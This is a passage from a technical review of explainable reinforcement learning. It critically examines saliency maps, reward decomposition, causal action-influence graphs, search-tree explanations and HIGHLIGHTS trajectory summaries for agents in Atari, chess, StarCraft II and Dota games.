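4. An experimenter can carry out the intervention. If the prediction fails, the map doesn't support the explanation, however well the two seemed to fit.

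They then checked how often researchers take the last step. Of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, 11 used maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in all. In every claim, the researchers took the salient areas to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty claims also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

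### Three tests in Atari games

Atrey and colleagues ran their own interventions with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game state directly. The game then draws the edited state as a normal frame, whereas blurring a patch of the screen produces an image the game would never draw.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers. Tunnels are often bright on saliency maps, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at them. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moves the tunnel but leaves it intact. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore the original pattern. At the least, what the agent had learned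 about tunnels depended on their position.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the score remained about as salient as before.

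They also measured whether the changes in saliency followed the changes in reward. For object saliency, the method of Iyer and colleagues, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so saliency accounted for at most about 7.5% of the variation. (The text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With a thousand time steps, even a weak correlation can be significant.)

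The Amidar result is less damaging to saliency maps than it may seem. The maps marked the score as important, and altering the score did hurt the agent's play, but the maps couldn't show how the agent used it. The agent might also have played worse simply because it had never seen those scores at that stage of a game.

The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. In perturbation maps from 1,000 frames of ordinary play, all five enemies weakly followed this pattern, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. Something else that varies with distance during ordinary play may have produced the original pattern.

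The third step of the argument is the weakest. An agent may have learned a narrow rule, such as aiming at the gap on the right, because its own tunnels usually appear there. A saliency map that changes when the tunnel moves would then be faithful to the agent. The Breakout test therefore refutes the general explanation that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not show that the map is wrong.

### Replacing the network's weights

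A more direct test of the maps is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. If a map looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing anything the network learned. Huber and colleagues applied this test, which earlier researchers had developed for image classifiers, to agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps for 1,000 states from each game.

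Most methods passed, including SARFA. The method of Greydanus and colleagues did poorly at the first step because its maps changed relatively little when the output layer, which produces the action values, was randomized. Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by altering one part of the method at a time. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes across all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that a score summed over every action isn't about the agent's decision.

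Passing the check is a low bar, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

### Uncovering the screen

Huber and colleagues therefore added a second test. They start with a black screen or random noise and uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the network's output for the agent's original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

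They measured the recovery of two outputs, the Q-value and the *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state. The advantage bears more directly on why the agent preferred this action. The table shows the average area for the advantage, with maps of random numbers for comparison.

| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
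| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA had the best result of any method in three of the four games with a black screen, but it did worse than random numbers in all four with noise. The results vary a lot between states, so the smaller gaps may mean little, but SARFA clearly has no lead in the noise version of the test.

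The reason is that Huber and colleagues made these SARFA maps by covering parts of the screen in black. When they used noise instead, the area on the noise test rose to 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0.73 in Frostbite, while performance on the black test fell to about the level of random maps. A map made this way shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage, and a different kind can give a different map.

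The results also depended on the choice of output. For the Q-value on a black screen, a simpler method that slides a black square across the image reached 5.65 in Frostbite, compared with 1.53 for SARFA. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. SARFA's design implies this, since the score reflects how well the game is going but has little bearing on which action to take next.

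The SARFA figures are less certain because the appendix by Huber and colleagues defines $K$ as the KL divergence, while Puri and colleagues define it as $1/(1+D_{KL})$. If the code follows the appendix, it gives a score of zero to a feature that affects only the chosen action, which is the kind of feature SARFA is supposed to find.

In *Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen describes another metric, which checks whether the features credited for a behaviour indicate the actions that make it up. On Pac-Man and Atari games, perturbation methods did significantly better than the alternatives. They may well be the best kind available, even though their results depend on which perturbation is used.

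### Positions that never occur in play

All perturbation methods run the network on altered inputs, but training doesn't ensure that it behaves sensibly on inputs unlike its training data. Wäldchen and colleagues describe how to exploit this by building a second network whose outputs match the first's on every realistic input but differ on unrealistic ones. The two networks behave identically in use, yet their saliency maps can differ almost arbitrarily. Researchers have used this technique to hide classifiers' biases from several popular methods.

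Board games make the problem worse in one respect, because the smallest possible change to a chess position involves a whole piece, whereas a slightly blurred photograph is still close to the original. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) argues that most existing saliency methods are unsuitable for chess because moving even one piece usually changes the nature of the position.

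Removing a piece is more complicated when the network's input includes past positions, as in AlphaZero-style networks. The ones Hammersborg and Strümke studied receive the current board and the seven before it. If an investigator removes a knight from the current board only, the input shows a knight vanishing without a capture. Removing it from all eight boards avoids this, but if the knight captured a piece in the last few moves, that piece now disappears with nothing capturing it.

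One remedy is to train the agent on incomplete inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Wäldchen and colleagues did this for Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four of their own. During self-play, they hid the colours of up to half the discs on the board, chosen at random. The agent's input still showed which spaces were occupied, and therefore which moves were legal.

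This allowed two tests. The first used 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move, and checked whether the three most salient discs formed a line of four with that move. With estimated Shapley values, at least two of the three discs were part of such a line in at least 75% of the positions. Several faster methods with weaker theoretical foundations did better, including plain gradients.

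The second test was a tournament. Each saliency method picked the half of the discs whose colours the agent could see, and the agent had to choose its moves using only that information. Every pair of methods played 1,000 games. DeepShap (a fast approximation to Shapley values) and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) were among the best. A method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input came last. In one position, the agent blocked a threat when it had full information, but let the opponent win when it saw only the discs chosen by one of the weaker methods.

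The drawback of this remedy is that it explains a different and weaker agent. Against a tree search with 1,000 simulations, the agent trained on full information won 94% of its games, the one trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66%, and the one trained with up to all of them hidden won 47%. In many positions, this last agent's moves became essentially random when it could see less than half the colours. The approach is also hard to apply to chess, where the legal moves depend on the type and colour of each piece.

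Hammersborg and Strümke trained a new network to imitate the move probabilities of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned by self-play. They also trained a second network to delete as much of the board as it can. The imitator never receives the deleted pieces, so it can't be using them directly. But in a checkmate-in-one puzzle, the king about to be mated got a low importance score. They suspect that the network could infer the king's position because it stood next to its rook in a common arrangement. When they moved the king to a more unusual square, its score rose. A piece with a low score may therefore still matter to the decision. They concede that their method may lead the network to disguise information instead of discarding it.

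### Maps as a source of hypotheses

A user of saliency maps can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that maps are a good place to start. Atrey and colleagues also recommend them for exploration. This worked in one case from their survey. Maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent led Annasamy and Sycara to suspect that the agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves.

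*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also says that maps have mainly been used as an exploratory tool so far, and proposes measuring them systematically throughout training. It cites earlier work in which the maps of Atari agents gradually came to resemble human gaze patterns as the agents played better. But resemblance to human gaze has the same weakness as agreement with chess experts.

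Board games are well suited to testing such hypotheses because an experimenter can set up almost any position. The SARFA map for Bb6 highlights the knight on a4, which suggests that the agent plays the move because the knight protects the bishop. Removing the knight is a poor test because White also loses a piece. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, one that changes more than the experimenter intends. A better test is to move the knight to a square where it no longer guards b6. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should become less likely to play Bb6, and more likely again if another white piece guards the square instead.

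## Explaining a choice by its expected consequences

Saliency maps relate a decision to the agent's current state, whereas chess players usually justify a move by what it leads to and compare it with a move they rejected. A *contrastive explanation* does the same for an agent. It answers the question "why action $a$ rather than action $b$?" by naming the differences between the consequences the agent forecasts for each.

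Comparing the agent's action $a$ with a single alternative $b$ requires forecasts for only two actions, even when thousands are available, but someone has to choose $b$. The agent's second choice is often a poor $b$ in a large action space. Many of OpenAI Five's 8,000 to 80,000 actions, for example, differ only in their delay, which sets the frame on which a command takes effect. The second choice after an attack may well be the same attack a thirtieth of a second later. A terrible $b$ isn't informative either, since almost any $a$ beats it. The most useful $b$ is usually the action that the person asking had expected, which could be any of the available actions.

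### Splitting the reward into types

An agent that learns Q-values already has a forecast for every action, but each forecast is a single number. If $Q(s,a)=8$ and $Q(s,b)=5$, the agent prefers $a$ by 3, and nothing in the two numbers shows where the 3 comes from. *Reward decomposition* makes this visible. Before training, the designer splits the reward into a set $C$ of types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and the agent learns a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each type $c$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

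$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a)$$

Saulières credits Erwig, Juozapaitis and their colleagues with two explanations that build on this. The *reward difference explanation* compares two actions type by type. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as

$$\Delta(s,a,b)=\vec Q(s,a)-\vec Q(s,b)$$

where $\vec Q$ is the list of all the $Q_c$. In an invented example, an agent chooses between attacking an enemy fort and attacking an enemy tank:

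| Reward type | Attack fort ($a$) | Attack tank ($b$) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort destroyed | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Enemy fort damaged | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Town damaged | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | +3 |

With twenty reward types, such a list would be tedious to read. The *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it to the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. To find it, one adds up the disadvantages, here 3 + 1 = 4, and then adds up the advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total. The +5 exceeds 4 by itself, so the explanation is that attacking the fort is more likely to destroy it. If that advantage had been +3, the explanation would also have needed the +2. The short version omits the expected damage to a friendly fort, which may be what someone checking the agent would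 want to know about.

These explanations are faithful to the last step of the decision, because the agent chooses the action with the highest sum. They do not explain how each network computes its $Q_c$.

The reward types also need sensible names. Berner and colleagues list 21 kinds of reward for OpenAI Five, including a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero. They added the penalty because a kill also brings gold and experience, which would otherwise make the total reward too high. If someone had trained the agent with a decomposed reward, its explanations would have listed killing heroes as a disadvantage. In chess, the only reward is the result, so there is hardly anything to decompose.

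### Reward bars and saliency maps in a user study

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They wrote a small strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants, because participants might have paid attention to different decisions in StarCraft II, which has an enormous action space. The agent used a separate network for each of six reward types.

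One group of participants saw only the game. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing the $Q_c$ of every action, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the effect of the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). These p-values are probably too small, because the researchers assigned conditions to whole sessions but analysed participants as if they had assigned each one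 separately.

The explanations helped less with predictions. No group got better over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. In one case the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which is easy to guess for someone who isn't also trying to interpret maps and bars. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

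The bars did expose a flaw in what the agent had learned. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy losses from attacking its own side, even though it appeared to do so only when it had no other option. The agent had sometimes acted at random during training, so its Q-values included the losses expected from future random attacks on allies. It stopped acting at random after training, but its Q-values still included those losses. The bars therefore correctly displayed the network's predictions, but those predictions were wrong about the agent's own future behaviour. A contrastive explanation could have hidden this flaw, because a penalty that is about the same for every action cancels out when one Q-value is subtracted from another.

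### Causal chains in StarCraft II

Knowing an action's rewards explains little about how the action leads to them. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) try to explain this with an *action influence graph* in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Each node is a variable of the game, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second when the agent takes a particular action. Every variable has an equation for each action that affects it. People draw the arrows by hand, then use regression to fit the equations to data from the agent's training.

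The graph for StarCraft II has four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training offensive units and attacking. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists its nine variables as the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks, the enemy's location, the number, health and location of the agent's units, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

To answer "why $a$?", the method follows the chain of arrows from the first effect of $a$ to the variables that bring reward. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first and last links. To answer "why not $b$?", it also follows the chain for $b$, uses the equations to estimate the values along it, and reports only the differences between the two.

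In the published example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot and two barracks, and it builds another supply depot. A user asks why it didn't build barracks. The answer is that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This answer is based on the contrast between the one depot the agent has and the three that are optimal according to the model. But it doesn't include what building barracks would have led to, so it is contrastive mainly in form.

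Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched clips of the agent and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence graph | 10.90 |
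| More detailed version of the graph | 10.20 |
| Names of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People shown the simpler graph scored significantly higher than those shown the relevant variables (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). (These p-values follow the paper's comparison table; its text swaps them.) The more detailed graph was not significantly better than either. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing about the agent from watching it. The best explanations raised scores by about two and a half points. None of the explanations significantly increased trust in the agent.

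The reduction to four actions is a serious limitation. The graph leaves out which units act and where, so it cannot represent a question such as "why attack this base, and why with only half the army?" The agent was also much easier to explain than AlphaStar, because Madumal and colleagues trained it on a simplified version of the game.

Another problem, which a larger graph would not solve, is that the graph describes the game and not the agent's network. If two agents build a supply depot in the same state for different reasons, they get nearly the same explanation. Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations can predict the agent's next action, and in StarCraft II the predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time. But they give no baseline, such as the accuracy of always naming the most common of the four actions.

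*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the arrows in its causal graph from data instead of relying on people to draw them. It also has to simplify StarCraft II first, because a program can't work out what causes what among hundreds of variables. The agent decides only which of four things to build, if any, and simple rules determine where to put it. The learned graph has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, even though workers gather resources, because the agent had rarely tried building more workers and the data contained too little evidence of the effect. An explanation from this graph would therefore omit that workers bring in money, which is one of the most basic facts about the game.

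### Taking a large action apart

Because AlphaStar chooses the parts of an action one after another, contrasts can stay manageable even in its full action space. With three parts (type, units and target), the probability of the whole action is a product of three probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio between two actions splits into three terms:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\log\frac{\pi(\text{type}_a)}{\pi(\text{type}_b)}+\log\frac{\pi(\text{units}_a|\text{type}_a)}{\pi(\text{units}_b|\text{type}_b)}+\log\frac{\pi(\text{target}_a|\text{type}_a,\text{units}_a)}{\pi(\text{target}_b|\text{type}_b,\text{units}_b)}$$

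Every probability on the right also depends on the state $s$. Suppose $a$ sends ten units to attack the northern base and $b$ sends the same ten to attack the southern one. The first two terms are zero, so the preference comes entirely from the choice of target, and an investigator can ignore the other $10^{26}$ possibilities. If $b$ is a retreat, the first term measures how strongly the agent preferred attacking to retreating. The later terms are then hard to interpret, because a target for an attack and a target for a retreat are not options in the same decision.

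In its games against the world champions, OpenAI Five had an average of 8.1 available commands per step, few enough to compare one by one before considering targets and delays.

The teams behind these agents published less than this. The animation accompanying DeepMind's 2019 announcement of AlphaStar showed some of the places the agent was considering clicking, some of the things it was considering building, and a predicted outcome for the game. It didn't show how the predicted outcome would change with each option.

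### Forecasts of events

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, describe how OpenAI trained the extra networks that predicted which buildings a hero would help destroy. The training target for an event at step $t$ is

$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\,x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1-\tfrac{1}{900}$. The agent acts 7.5 times a second, so an event one minute away is 450 steps away and has a target of $\gamma^{450}\approx0.61$. An output of 0.61 could therefore mean a certain attack in a minute or a 61% chance of an attack right now. Training used slices of 34 seconds, and at the end of each slice the network's own forecast stood in for the unknown future, much as in learning a value function.

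In the second game against the world champions, the forecasts predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds, the team had approached that tower, and the forecasts now included a tower at the enemy's base. After another 36 seconds, the enemy came to defend and the forecast of an attack disappeared, as it had in the first game. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

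Experienced spectators, who have no influence on the agent's plans, can also often tell which tower will fall next. Raiman and colleagues don't report training the same kind of network on the visible game state alone, which would show how much the agent's internal state adds. The forecasts are about the current state, not particular actions, so they can't show what the agent expected from the option it rejected.

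OpenAI's program for choosing heroes compares options by their predicted chance of winning. Before a match, the teams take turns picking five heroes each. Berner and colleagues computed OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups from a pool of 17 heroes. The program picks the hero with the highest worst-case chance and uses nothing but these predictions, so they are the reason for its choices. In the first game against the world champions, the human team's first pick raised OpenAI Five's predicted chance from 52.8% to 65.1%.

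But like any value learned by self-play, the forecast is for games in which OpenAI Five plays both sides. The program gave the hero Earthshaker a low value because the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of his abilities. A human team that can use the ability well has no reason to accept that value.

### Reading a search tree

An agent that searches, such as AlphaZero, records the consequences it examines. For each move at the root of the search tree, the record includes a visit count, an average value, and a *principal variation*, the best line of play for both sides after that move. An investigator can compare moves $a$ and $b$ on all three without training anything new.

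Visit counts are the easiest of these to misread. In the earlier example, 480 simulations went to 3...Nf6 and 240 to 3...a6. The search always follows the move with the highest score, so the scores of moves that it keeps visiting end up roughly equal. If the network gave both moves a probability of 0.4 and the constant $c$ is 0.85, average values of 0.05 and 0.03 produce these counts:

$$0.05+0.85\cdot0.4\cdot\frac{\sqrt{800}}{481}\;\approx\;0.03+0.85\cdot0.4\cdot\frac{\sqrt{800}}{241}\;\approx\;0.07$$

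A difference of 0.02 in value is thus enough to double the visits. But the counts would also be two to one if the two moves had the same value and the network had given the first move twice the probability of the second. In one case 3...Nf6 gets more visits because the search estimated a higher value for it, and in the other because the network had already given it a higher probability. An explanation needs to show the network's probabilities along with the counts to distinguish these cases.

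The tree is too large to read, so Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, built an interface that shows people a small part of it. Their agent learned by self-play to play Tug of War, a game they made with the StarCraft II engine. Every 30 seconds, each player spends money on buildings that produce troops, and there can be tens of thousands of ways to spend it. The agent looks two turns ahead. A learned Q-function selects 20 of its own actions and 10 of the opponent's for the first turn, then 5 and 3 for the second, and a learned model predicts the state after each turn. This still gives 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 final states. The interface first shows only the principal variation, and the user can open other branches.

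Five people who had built the system spent about four hours looking for mistakes in 13 games the agent had lost. They focused on decisions just before a sudden drop in the predicted chance of winning, and on decisions where the predictions varied a lot between actions. They found several kinds of impossible prediction. A damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. The opponent had troops on the field without the building that produces them. In one line, the agent's base had almost no health left, but the tree continued for another turn and gave the agent some chance of winning.

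Lam and colleagues then wrote a script to look for bases that regained health, and found the error just before the end in four of the six lost games they checked. Such errors are easier to judge than moves because judging them requires knowing only the rules, not the best strategy. The team didn't correct the predictions and rerun the search, so it isn't clear whether the errors caused any of the losses. They also didn't compare the testers with people who lacked the interface, and the testers knew the system unusually well.

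The tree can explain why an action was rejected only if it contains that action. For the thousands of actions outside the top 20, the only explanation is that the Q-function ranked them lower, and the Q-function is a neural network whose rankings are not explained further.

### Asking the tree questions

In a 2020 workshop paper, *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers argued for research on explaining search. Some later methods let users ask questions about the search tree instead of browsing it. Frameworks from 2024 and 2025 translate a question into a logical formula and check it against the tree. One uses computation tree logic, which can express that something happens on every branch or on at least one. For example, a chess player could ask whether Black loses the queen on every searched branch after 3...Qg5. However, experts have to write new templates and variables for each new problem,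 as Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

Lu and colleagues use a language model without the logic. The model identifies which state and action the question is about. A rule-based check, with a person involved, then determines whether the search has explored that part of the tree enough. If it hasn't, the system runs more simulations there. The language model writes the answer from the resulting counts, values and risks.

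The method was tested on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid and has four possible moves. The language model correctly identified the action being asked about only 15 times, which isn't promising for games with thousands of actions. Fifteen of the final answers passed all the checks for key evidence, but the checks covered only whether an answer mentioned the evidence, not whether it made sense. The one answer printed in the paper gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% and later as 78.4%. It also attributes the agent's decision not to move right to that move's 60.0% risk, although the move the agent chose had a risk of 58.4%. The study included no test with users.

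*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) looks for better evidence in additions to the search. One well-known addition, the MCTS-Solver, marks positions that the search has proved to be won or lost. If $b$ leads to a proven loss, that is conclusive evidence against choosing it, which an average over simulations can't provide.

### Is the displayed line the reason for the move?

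Reading a principal variation as "the agent played $a$ because it expected this to happen" is nearly right for the Tug of War agent. The agent assumes best play by both sides, so the value of each action is exactly the value at the end of its best line, and the agent compares these values.

AlphaZero instead averages over simulations, and the displayed line may contribute very little to the average. Suppose that only 12 of the 480 simulations through 3...Nf6 reach the end of the principal variation. If that position's value were 0.4 lower, the average would fall by 12/480 × 0.4 = 0.01. The value of 3...Nf6 would drop from 0.05 to 0.04, still above the 0.03 for 3...a6. The displayed line would be an example of what the search examined, but most of the support for the move would come from other lines.

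This arithmetic holds the search fixed, but in a real search the lower value would shift simulations to other lines. A proper test would lower the value at the end of the displayed line, or forbid one of its moves, and run the search again. If the agent chooses the same move, the line wasn't necessary for the choice. Neither Lam and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tried this.

Extra simulations create a similar problem for rejected moves. Suppose the search visited move $b$ only three times, and a thousand more simulations, run after a user asks about $b$, show that it loses the queen. That is a good reason not to play $b$, but it can't be why the agent rejected the move, because the agent hadn't discovered the loss yet. The search made so few visits largely because the network gave $b$ a low probability, and the tree doesn't show how the network arrived at that probability.

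## Trajectory analysis across a very large state space

A search tree covers one decision, but a person deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how it behaves in general, and nobody can watch it in every state. Even if each of AlphaZero's 44 million training games had reached 100 new positions, together they would have included fewer than one in $10^{37}$ of the chess positions that Plaat estimates exist. Trajectory methods select or group stretches of play so that a person can study a few and predict what the agent does elsewhere.

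### Summaries of important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the task as choosing $k$ trajectories of $l$ consecutive states from records of the agent's play. The limit $k$ is there because viewers have limited time. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states where the choice of action makes a big difference. It measures the importance of a state as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

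The idea of state importance is older, and Saulières credits it to work by Clouse from 1996.

In the experiments, the algorithm runs the agent through 50 games and keeps a list of five clips. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one on the list, a clip of the new state replaces the clip of the old one. Each clip has 40 states: the important one, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. The algorithm then skips the next 50 states to avoid overlaps.

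The five most important moments may all look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list. Suppose the list for a Pac-Man agent includes escaping a ghost (importance 9) and eating a power pill (importance 4), and the agent then escapes again (importance 7). The basic algorithm would drop the power pill to make room for the second escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes and discards the second, because 7 is less than 9.

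Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people saw clips of two agents at a time and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The paper gives p = 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.008. The first clips were especially misleading about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early in the game.

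In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise how much it leaves out.

### Why the gap fails in chess

The agents in these experiments could choose from at most four actions. Amir and Amir warn that their measure might not make sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Chess is a clear example, since almost every position offers a terrible move. The Q-values in this table are invented.

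| Position | Best move | Second-best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with several sound moves | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Only one move avoids a loss | 0.00 | −0.80 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Endgame that almost any move wins | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.40 | 1.38 | 0.01 |

Ranking positions by the difference in value between the best and worst moves puts the easy endgame first and the position with only one good move last. If the worst move always loses outright, its value is close to −1, so the difference is roughly the value of the best move plus one. A summary based on this ranking would mostly show positions in which the agent is already winning. The difference between the best and second-best moves identifies the position where the agent has to find a particular move.

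The second gap is also easier to estimate from AlphaZero's search, because the search usually visits the top two moves many times but may never visit the worst.

For the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, Huber, Weitz and colleagues had to use the gap to the second-best action instead of the worst in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020). Two of their three agents clearly avoided some actions, so they had learned little about what those actions were worth, and the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. The baseline in *I Don't Think So* (2021) also uses the gap to the second-best action, although the paper's own method selects states where two agents disagree. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses the gap to the second-best action for Ms. Pac-Man but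 the gap to the worst for a driving game with five actions. *From Actions to Words* (2025) keeps the original formula for its baseline.

Measuring the gap between the best and second-best actions instead creates a new problem when actions overlap. In Ms. Pac-Man, "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect. If both save the agent from a ghost and every other action is fatal, the gap is about zero, and the summary omits a dangerous moment. OpenAI Five would have this problem constantly, because many of its actions differ only in their delay. An investigator could first group equivalent actions, then measure the gap between, for example, the best attack and the best action of any other kind.

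### Adding saliency maps or reward bars

A clip shows what the agent does but not why. Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps would help explain this, using a method that passes the chosen action's Q-value backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent on the normal score, one that got rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed each of 134 people recruited online either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without the maps overlaid.

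Participants first selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose the better player in each pair.

| Clips shown | Score for selecting objects | Better agent chosen, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Random with saliency maps | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 2.1 |
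| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Guessing would give 1.5 correct choices out of 3, so people who saw random clips without maps learned almost nothing about which agent was better. Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips led to significantly better results than random clips on both tasks (p = 0.008 for objects and p = 0.014 for choosing agents). With maps, the improvement was significant only for objects.

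The maps made no significant difference to either score. They may have helped people describe the strategies in their own words (p = 0.088), mainly by showing that the agents responded to the area right around Pac-Man. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. The maps also changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the network's last layers, so they give little information about why the agent chose one action over another.

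Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward decomposition, in which bars show how much of each type of reward the agent expects. After screening, 127 people took part in the driving study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study. They judged whether an agent preferred one of two rewards, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, or had no preference.

The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips did better than random ones only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002), and adding the HIGHLIGHTS selection to the bars did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either game. The combination looked best for a driving agent with two similar preferences, with 55% accuracy against 44% for bars on randomly chosen states, but the confidence intervals overlap. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pellets, even the best group identified the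 preference only 31% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers.

As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task favours the bars because they show almost exactly what participants had to work out. People who saw bars also got still images instead of videos, so the study can't separate the effect of the bars from that of the format.

Neither study had participants predict the agent's action in a state they hadn't seen, which is the most direct test of a summary. According to Huber and colleagues, other researchers have used this test for summaries made up of the states from which a learning algorithm could best reconstruct the policy. People predicted actions better when the algorithm's assumptions matched their own way of reasoning.

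### Maps of the agent's activations

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV needs a measure of how similar two states are. Huber and colleagues compared pixels, but a small visual difference can matter a lot to the agent. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives an example from Seaquest. When the submarine surfaces, it refills its air if it has rescued a diver and loses a life if it hasn't, but only a few pixels show whether it has a diver.

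Zahavy and colleagues therefore grouped states by the network's activations. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output a Q-value for each action, in three Atari games. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the agent.
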